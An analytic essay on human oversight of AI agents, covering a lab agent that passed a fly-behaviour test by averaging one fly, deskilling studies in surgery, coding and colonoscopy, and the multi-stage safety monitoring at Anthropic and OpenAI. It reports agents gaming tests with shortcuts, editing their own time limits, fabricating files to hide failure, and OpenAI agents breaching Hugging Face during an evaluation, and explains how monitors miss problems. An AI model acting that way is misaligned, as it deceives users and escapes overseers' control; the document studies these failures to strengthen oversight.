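Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the ways an agent can depart from what its user wanted. The agent can misread the goal, choose a poor plan, or carry out a good plan badly. In the one-fly case, the goal was suitable and the output acceptable, but the agent skipped a step between them. The one-frame error could make the labels wrong even if the plan was perfect.

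Passi and Singh give another example from The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Its developers published further work in Nature in 2026 on automating AI research.

A user can narrow the gap by writing more of the plan herself, and the laboratory team debated how much to write. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only have to assemble it. In one small experiment, Ryo found that the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost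 more because the agent had to process more text.

Telling the agent to average each fly's speeds separately would probably have prevented the one-fly shortcut. But to give that instruction, a scientist would have to foresee the shortcut or write out every routine step in case the agent skipped one.

### Why a pause button is not enough

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

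- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** she can direct its work, for example by limiting its tools or ruling out certain approaches.
- **Intervention:** she can stop, redirect or correct it in time.

Intervention depends on the other three. Suppose a scientist had been watching the one-fly run and could pause it. She would have had no reason to do so unless she knew that agents sometimes substitute a convenient sample for the full data, and could see that this one was using a single fly. If she paused it but could not make it use every fly, it might continue with the same shortcut.

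In the systems Passi and Singh have observed, builders mostly emphasise intervention and sometimes control. Passi and Singh suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

Passi and Singh's four conditions don't cover the overseer's motives, whereas *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, says the overseer's intentions should also fit the role. A scientist with a deadline might meet all four conditions and still accept a passing result without opening the trace.

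### Ninety messages about two cities

Reading the trace can take longer than doing the task. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system from 2024 in which five agents divide up planning, coding, running code, reading files and browsing the web. In one run, the agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, even if a log is as easy to read as ordinary prose.

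Passi and Singh cite these figures to show how hard it is to review even a simple task. They don't mention that the agents got the answer wrong (the correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu), or that Epperson and colleagues chose the question because the system consistently failed it. Failed runs may be longer than successful ones, so 90 messages may not be typical of simple questions.

The same research provides better evidence of the difficulty. Six people with computer science backgrounds had 15 minutes to diagnose each of two failed runs, and spent about 10 of those minutes reading before they tried any changes. They described the errors equally well with a new debugging tool and with a reduced version of it. Eight other people tried to steer the agents to the right answer using a list of the known errors, but only two succeeded. Everyone in the study knew that the agents had failed,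 whereas the biologists had no such warning about the one-fly run.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a later system from Microsoft Research that lets users plan with the agents, pause them and approve actions. These features give people more control, but someone still has to notice that something is wrong.

### Whether automatic checks would have caught the errors

The benchmark could have caught the one-fly shortcut automatically, for example by requiring a separate average for each fly. Copies of one fly would then have shown up as identical rows. A narrower tolerance would not have caught the shortcut reliably.

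Testing the agent's program on changed data would also work. Suppose the team doubles the speeds of flies A, B, D and E and leaves C's speed unchanged. The correct average with the light off rises from 10 to 18 mm/s, but a program that uses only fly C still returns 10. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) recommends this kind of test, in which the evaluator changes the data and knows how the answer should change. A correct answer on unchanged data does not show how much the agent relied on the data.

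*Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (2026) found a similar shortcut in agents that solve equations from physics. Under the original prompt, about one in ten passing results came from a program that returned the target without solving the equation. The paper recommends rerunning accepted programs, unchanged, on variants of the task.

To find the one-frame error, the team could add an abrupt leg movement at a known frame and see where the label appears. Changing the flies' speeds would not necessarily reveal this error. The team could also compare every label with a reference, which would expose the two errors in ten. That works only if the reference is correct, and the equations study found a sign error in ten of its own benchmark's tasks.

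Evaluators can also grade the agent's evidence separately from its conclusion. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) does this for agents in simulated laboratories. A language model reads the record of each run and judges both whether the answer is right and whether the agent obtained evidence for it during that run. This could catch an agent that used only one fly, if the grading criteria require evidence from every fly and the model applies those criteria correctly.

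Checking only that an agent's report agrees with its own results would achieve much less. In *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for scientific analysis, agents' claims matched their results 91.8% of the time when the results were faithful to the scientific question and 91.0% when they were not. *SCIRIGOR* also warns that comparing work to an exact reference can reject a defensible alternative. Ryo had the same concern about the leg task. He accepted that a trained classifier could be as valid as a fixed cutoff, so a benchmark that required the cutoff would fail some sound work.

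Automatic checks could therefore have caught both errors, but somebody had to think of the checks first. The team learned about the one-fly shortcut by reviewing a run that had passed. They can now test for it automatically and spend their reading time on failures they haven't seen yet. Passi and Singh are right that people need to examine how agents work, but a person doesn't have to examine every run.

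### What one laboratory can support

The one-fly case shows that an agent can pass a scientific test by an unacceptable method, but not how often this happens, because Passi and Singh do not report how many passing runs the team reviewed or how many contained shortcuts. The equations study gives a rate, but only for one agent on one benchmark. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), which tests agents on gravitational-wave astronomy, also notes that similar scores can come from very different scientific processes, so the problem is not limited to fruit-fly research.

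The laboratory is also an unusual place to study oversight because the team's job is to find agents' failures. Scientists who use an agent to finish their own analysis may look less carefully. The study's conceptual basis is a paper on agent oversight that Passi published in September 2025, before the earliest fieldnotes cited. The four conditions were therefore not discovered in this fieldwork, and the cases illustrate the framework more than they test it. Passi also co-wrote the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues and, with Mitchell and Ghosh, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so those two papers do not independently confirm this one.

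Passi and Singh recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. In the one-fly case, clicking on the average might have revealed that it came from a single fly. But making an agent's work easier to inspect may not make people better at judging it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for Magentic-UI that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

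In these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A biologist could make the same mistake if the trace showed only that the agent had "computed average speeds".

Another recommendation is that builders show users selected information suited to their field and task, instead of everything. Ryo's plot of the leg tips is a useful cue of this kind. However, the company behind a general coding agent is unlikely to know to check whether a fly's legs alternate, so the laboratory would have to supply such cues itself. Builders could help by making them easy to add. They could also explain more clearly what an agent's settings do, as Passi and Singh suggest.

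The fieldwork gives less support to the recommendations for deployers, which include access to records after a failure, review by teams as well as individuals, and enough time and authority for whoever oversees an agent. Ryo's team already had the time and expertise to examine runs, and Passi and Singh did not compare it with a laboratory that lacked them. They also warn that users may become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they could not prevent, but Passi and Singh take this idea from Elish's earlier work and report no case of it in the laboratory.

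One of their proposals, that deployers report unsound methods as incidents alongside security breaches, does follow directly from the one-fly case. The run involved no breach and no wrong number, so an ordinary incident report would have left it out. A deployer that adopted this rule would also have to pay someone to read the traces of runs that passed.

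## How long use changes the reviewer's skill and attention

The laboratory team could recognise the one-fly shortcut because its members knew how to do the analysis themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use AI agents for long enough lose this kind of knowledge, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has five steps:

1. The system does more of the task, so the person gets less practice.
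2. She follows what is happening less closely.
3. She relies more on the system and on superficial signs of quality, such as fluent writing.
4. She misses more errors.
5. The developer treats her approvals as evidence of success and trains the system on them, which makes its errors harder to notice.

The first two steps extend Bainbridge's 1983 work on plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new data, so each step depends on other people's studies, and there is less evidence for the later steps.

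Those studies also measure different problems. A trainee may never learn to do a task, an experienced person may forget how, and someone who can still do it may look less carefully because a machine usually helps. Taking the machine away might alone restore that last person's attention, but it would not teach the trainee the task.

### Surgeons who got too little practice

Some of the best fieldwork on loss of practice is about da Vinci, a surgical robot that gives no advice. It holds the instruments while a surgeon controls them from a console a few feet from the patient. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites, and also studied how surgeons learn at 13 leading US teaching hospitals.

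Open surgery usually takes two people, so a senior surgeon needs help from a resident, a doctor in training. The robot lets the surgeon do most of the operation alone. Beane, who had observed close to a thousand hours of surgery, estimated in *Beyond safety* (Robohub, 2015) that residents got ten to twenty times less operating time with the robot. They mostly watched on a screen. A second console let the surgeon hand over control, but it did not noticeably increase residents' operating time. Surgeons were responsible for the patient and had good reason to keep control. Beane saw an expert remove possibly cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and, on another day, a resident struggle for forty minutes to do the same.

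The practice residents did get was also worse. *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (UC Santa Barbara, 2020) reports that surgeons gave them frequent, very public feedback and kept taking back the controls.

Only a minority of residents became competent, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane found that this contributed to overspecialised surgeons and a shortage of experts.

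This is strong evidence that a technology can deprive novices of practice without anyone intending it. It can't show whether people come to rely on a machine's judgement, because the surgeon made all the decisions. But a junior programmer whose employer gives the routine work to an agent is in much the same position as the residents.

### Learning to code with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how much people learn when an AI system helps with the work. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

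The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research was done. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to find out why. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio worked. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance.

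Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or fix their code, and they fell into three groups that averaged between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked about concepts or requested explanations, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. But people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may already have been better programmers.

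The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. The results are good evidence that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but they don't show what happens over a year in a job. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with agents, which require even less of the user. That seems likely, though they did not test it.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with optional AI assistance, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, although they may have asked because they were already struggling. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The results suggest that people who used AI alongside practice got through the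 qualifying rounds, while those who used it instead of practice did not.

An employer may not notice the difference, because both kinds of programmer can produce the same work with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general measurement problem. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn, while experiments measure learning but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

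### Endoscopists before and after AI

Beane's residents and Shen and Tamkin's programmers had not yet learned the skill. People usually cite a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, as evidence that experts lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen. The doctors had practised for an average of almost 28 years, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

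Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy centres that, after introducing an AI tool, switched it on for some days and off for others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done on "off" days in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

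If the tool caused the drop, trials that compare a doctor's results with and without AI could overstate its benefit. Suppose a doctor found adenomas in 28% of patients before she started using the tool. Once she is used to it, she finds them in 30% of patients with it and 22% without it. A trial at that point would measure a benefit of eight percentage points, although her detection rate with the tool is only two points higher than it was before she started using it.

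But the study had no control group, and other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The true increase in colonoscopies was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool arrived. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

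The patients were also slightly younger after the introduction, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centres that started with higher rates. They take this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected, but rates that are high partly by chance also tend to fall when measured again.

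Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. An earlier eye-tracking study, which Zhou describes, found that people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when a detection tool was on. If doctors had got used to waiting for the tool to mark a polyp, they might have searched less actively when it was off.

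A Norwegian trial fits the idea of a temporary lapse. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

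| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a small lasting loss, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69, although the two studies counted different things.

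Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the tool is removed completely, because the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. In their own trial, the inexperienced doctors were learning throughout, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial's measure also excludes small polyps.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that experts lose existing skills is therefore weak, much weaker than the evidence that novices learn less.

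### From reliance to missed errors

The next steps are about people's awareness of a system's work and their reliance on it. For awareness, Mitchell and colleagues draw on older automation research, interviews and first-hand accounts. Some developers, for example, feel distant from code they have to review. This evidence makes the step plausible, but people's descriptions of their own attention are a poor measure of how it changes over months.

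Reliance is easier to document. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a chatbot's fluent style or its citations as a sign that its answer was accurate. But people can rely too much on a system on the first day they use it. To show that long use causes overreliance, a study would have to find that reliance grows with use and that experience of a reliable system doesn't justify the growth. Approval fatigue grows within a session, but it might be gone by the next day.

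There is even less evidence on missed errors. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the coding experiment measured how many of an AI system's mistakes people missed. Searching an unmarked screen for polyps takes a somewhat different skill from judging whether a marked spot is really a polyp, so a doctor could get worse at the first and stay good at the second. A direct test would plant similar errors in the same reviewers' work every few months and compare how many they caught.

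The last step is hypothetical. Suppose an agent can present a plan in full or as a short, confident summary. A tired reviewer approves 95% of the summaries but only 70% of the full plans, because the details raise questions. If the developer trains the agent to get more approvals, the agent will learn to write summaries. Reviewers will then see less detail, and even an alert one may miss a flaw.

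Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and cite no case of a deployed agent that changed in this way. They do cite research on parts of it, showing that people prefer chatbots that agree with them and that agents sometimes conceal a failure, for example by fabricating a file. Whether the loop occurs in practice depends on how much developers train on users' approvals and whether they check those approvals against an independent measure of quality, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

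### Whether lost skill matters

Some skills can probably lapse without much harm. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer who forgets the exact form of a command can look it up. They argue that people who supervise AI still need to read code, find faults in it and understand the concepts behind it. But people may learn those skills by writing code, so an employer can't easily drop the writing and keep the other skills.

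Manual skill also matters when equipment fails. Beane's 2017 dissertation, *Operating in the shadows*, describes surgical teams who sometimes had to use a badly maintained, unreliable robot. Their patients did just as well because staff did extra, often unnoticed work to compensate.

A stronger objection is that better systems need less checking. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, so 5% of cases end in an uncaught error. A few years later, the system is right 98% of the time, and the reviewer is so out of practice that she catches only a tenth of its errors. The share of cases that end in an uncaught error has still fallen to 1.8%.

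If a faulty update cuts the system's accuracy to 70%, the rusty reviewer lets errors through in 27% of cases, compared with 15% before her skills declined. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often such failures occur and how much harm the errors do. It clearly is for a tool that sorts holiday photos, but a hospital would need someone to plan for these failures.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that perfect agents are unrealistic and that current laws and safety frameworks still depend on human oversight. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The distinction is fair, but some of their evidence is weak. They cite brain recordings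 that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a reviewer will miss an error.

### Pauses, rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies but do not test them. Some interrupt the work. For example, a reviewer might have to record her own view before seeing the system's, or say what evidence would change her mind. Others change the schedule, with compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. Deployers could also require reviewers to practise the underlying task unaided. They could plant known errors, and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining.

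Planting errors has the advantage of testing what matters, which is whether reviewers catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest timing reviews, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that her manager is watching for quick approvals can leave the window open while she does something else.

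Field evidence on rotation is indirect and not very encouraging. The Polish centres in effect rotated their doctors between working with and without AI, since the tool was off for 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies after its introduction. The drop in detection appeared in those unassisted procedures. If the tool caused it, regular work without AI was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian doctors, who stopped using their tool altogether, showed no lasting drop. A long break may therefore work better than alternating days, but neither study was designed to compare schedules.

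Remedies that make people think for themselves have some experimental support. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which encourages people to reflect on their own thinking, reduced how much they offloaded to language-model assistants. Doing more of the thinking should help people keep their skills, but testing this requires measuring those skills later, without the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company that sells agents has a reason to leave these features out.

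Reviewers need time to practise without AI. The residents Beane studied could use surgical simulators, but at most hospitals they had to give up sleep or time with their families to do it. Practising on real cases can harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with the tool and 31.9% before they had it. If a hospital switched the tool off so that they could practise, they might therefore miss polyps in seven or eight more patients out of every hundred. The hospital could avoid much of this by giving them paid hours to practise on recorded examinations.

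## How much human review remains inside AI companies

AI companies need an unusually large amount of human review because they use agents to help build their next models. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The engineers who give agents their tasks check at least some of the results, and safety staff separately look for agents that deceive people, exceed their permissions or sabotage research.

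*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the agents' activity those safety staff review. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the software that monitors them. In it, "handoff" means companies gradually delegating AI research to agents, including the review of other agents' work.

### From an agent's action to a human reader

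AI companies call the record of an agent's work a transcript or a trajectory, which is much the same as a trace. At Anthropic, safety review has four stages:

1. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and can block it.
2. A second monitor analyses transcripts afterwards and flags any that look harmful.
3. Other models filter and summarise the flagged transcripts.
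4. People review about 50 of the highest-priority cases each week.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, and the first monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that human reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. By then the agent has usually finished, so reviewers are too late to block its actions, but they can spot a pattern or suggest a new rule for the monitors.

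OpenAI expanded its system for monitoring AI agents after a security incident in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes four automated layers. Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewer model then checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs any suspicious activity. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network logs to determine whether to alert a person. The reviewer model, rather than a person, also checks a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, in case they missed something.

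### One transcript in a million

Anthropic has not published its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues work it out from two figures that it has published. The second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and it flags one or two in every thousand. The weekly total is therefore between:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts

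People review about 50 of these, so the share is between:

50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%, or one in a million

50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005%, or one in two million

People review one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. According to the Apollo report's summary, people review "less than 0.01%" of agent activity, a much looser limit that also has to hold for OpenAI.

The inputs match press accounts of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September page where the company released most of them. Mint reports the 100,000 flags, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the rate of one to two per thousand, and both report the 50 cases. In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) put human review at Anthropic at roughly thirty summaries a week. The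 number may have risen since, or the June and September figures may measure slightly different things.

The total number of transcripts is less certain. One billion decisions a month is about 230 million a week. Across 50 to 100 million transcripts, that is between two and five decisions each, which is very few for an agent doing research. Many transcripts may be short fragments of larger jobs, or the two monitors may cover different activity. The figures also exclude Anthropic's less-used platforms. One in a million is therefore a rough estimate of the share of transcripts that people read, and they may see a larger share of the work that matters.

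IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts that went to staff for review. Many of those came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 0.001% to 0.01% went to human review, at least ten times Anthropic's share.

But 1,000 conversations in five months is about 46 a week, almost the same as Anthropic's 50. The percentages differ because the reported volumes differ. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but the similarity suggests that staff time determines how many cases people review, and that the percentage reviewed will keep falling as companies run more agents.

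### What engineers check themselves

These percentages leave out the ordinary checking that engineers do. An engineer who reads an agent's code and asks for changes has reviewed the work, but that review doesn't count towards the 50 cases. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so people clearly take part in far more than one session in a million. But their replies don't show how carefully they read, and the same is true of customers who approve Claude Code's prompts.

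Anthropic surveyed and interviewed its own engineers in 2025, and in October 2026 it published a study of its workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues). The study found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If those six hours include time spent waiting for people, the agents were active for about 1.2 of them.

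Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", which means monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing.

Anthropic ran this study of its own staff, sells the agents they were using, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Employees may be reluctant to tell their employer that they approve work they haven't read. Records of hours and output avoid that problem, but they show only how long it would take to read everything, not how much people read.

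Junior technical positions also make up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise. If people learn to find faults in code partly by writing it, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests, these hiring changes could leave fewer people able to check agents' work in a few years.

OpenAI's figures suggest that its engineers still have many agent failures to notice and correct. *Research acceleration*, published by the company in November 2026, estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The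 question was hypothetical, but a team that made this trade would have fewer people to check the agents' work.

Engineers may also check less independently than they think. Help Net Security describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to what AI companies have published about their agents. When an agent submits code, it attaches its own account of what it did and why. The analysis suggests that even sharp reviewers tend to accept the agent's stated intention if they read that account first. The researchers predicted this from public documents and did not observe reviewers at work, though people in the studies of Magentic-UI made a similar mistake when an agent's process seemed reasonable.

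The safety monitors may not make up for this in time, because their warnings can arrive after an engineer has merged the code into the company's shared version.

### When people noticed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible.

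Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report from October, explains that OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on these evaluations, so reviewers had no alert to ignore. OpenAI was responsible for deciding which work to monitor, and that decision mattered more than how attentive any reviewer was.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. No one has published an independent validation of this replay, and OpenAI already knew what it was looking for when it improved the monitors.

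A separate incident in September is better evidence because it happened during a real training run. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's account, in which the monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that, so nearly all the delay came after human review had begun.

The reviewer may have spent the 2.5 hours understanding the problem or finding someone with the authority to stop the run, but the account that Pistillo and colleagues quote does not include the reason. OpenAI's most urgent alerts go to both its security and training teams. If the training team has to decide whether to stop a run, it faces the same conflict of interest as a developer supervising her own coding agent, because stopping delays the team's work.

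The Oxford and SaferAI analysis found that public documents often don't name a person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is finished, but no named role can withdraw that approval. Companies may well have settled this internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether the person who reads an alert can act on it.

### Whether fifty cases are enough

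Companies realistically have to select which transcripts people read. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags, the work would take about 8,300 hours each week, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. Reading every transcript at that speed would take more than 100,000 people.

Choosing transcripts at random would be a poor use of the few reviewers' time. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 contains a serious problem. Reviewing fifty random transcripts a week would turn up one such case about every 2,000 weeks, or 38 years. Even a mediocre monitor could do much better by selecting suspicious transcripts for people to review first. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others. This is encouraging, although the comparison with employee reports tests the monitor only on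 problems that people had noticed.

The objection is that people then see only what other models have selected for them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they check, particularly when the two are similar models. If a summary omits the one suspicious step, even a careful reader cannot find it. Help Net Security adds that a company may start using a new model before updating the monitoring rules written for the old one.

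An invented example shows how losses build up across the stages. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of serious problems, the filtering models pass half of those to people, and people recognise 90% of the problems they see:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 40.5% of serious problems caught

Perfect human reviewers would raise this only to 45%. If the filter passed on 90% instead of half, the result would be 72.9%. The best way to improve review might therefore be to improve a stage other than the human one, but a company can't know this without measuring each stage. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

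Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole review process by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already tests its screeners this way, by adding false images of weapons to their X-ray displays. Apollo has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published one on its human reviewers. The results would probably overstate how well reviewers usually perform, since people who suspect a test pay more attention.

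Apollo Research has a commercial interest here. According to its *Reducing the risk*, it is building a monitoring tool for coding agents and works with OpenAI to fix weaknesses it has found. The proposal is still sound, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors for individual reviewers. Fifty well-chosen cases a week could be plenty, but if the filter discards half of the serious problems, reviewers will not find those by reading more of the remaining cases.

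The Apollo report also argues, less convincingly, that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, people who review 50 a week would need years to clear them. At that rate it would take 100 weeks, but 5,000 is only 5% of the flags Anthropic already gets in a normal week, and other models deal with nearly all of those. The backlog would arise only if most of the 5,000 needed human review, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency.

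### Evaluators inside the company

Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic said on its September page that evaluators from several organisations would get access comparable to its internal risk teams' and would monitor measures such as those it was publishing.

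About a month later, Anthropic had carried out part of this. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

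METR was then the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and Reuters had reported days earlier that both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Security professionals disagreed about how much six people could do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it "the best news I've seen all week". Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the access but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell is right if the six try to read everything. They could learn more about human review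 by planting errors, or by watching people handle the 50 cases.

METR's most detailed published work on Anthropic so far came from a separate project, which mainly examined the speed of research, not how well people review agents. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes the assessment, released in November and based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

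The assessment also showed the limits of such access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped midway through the project. Anthropic itself estimated that, in one week in July, safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research.

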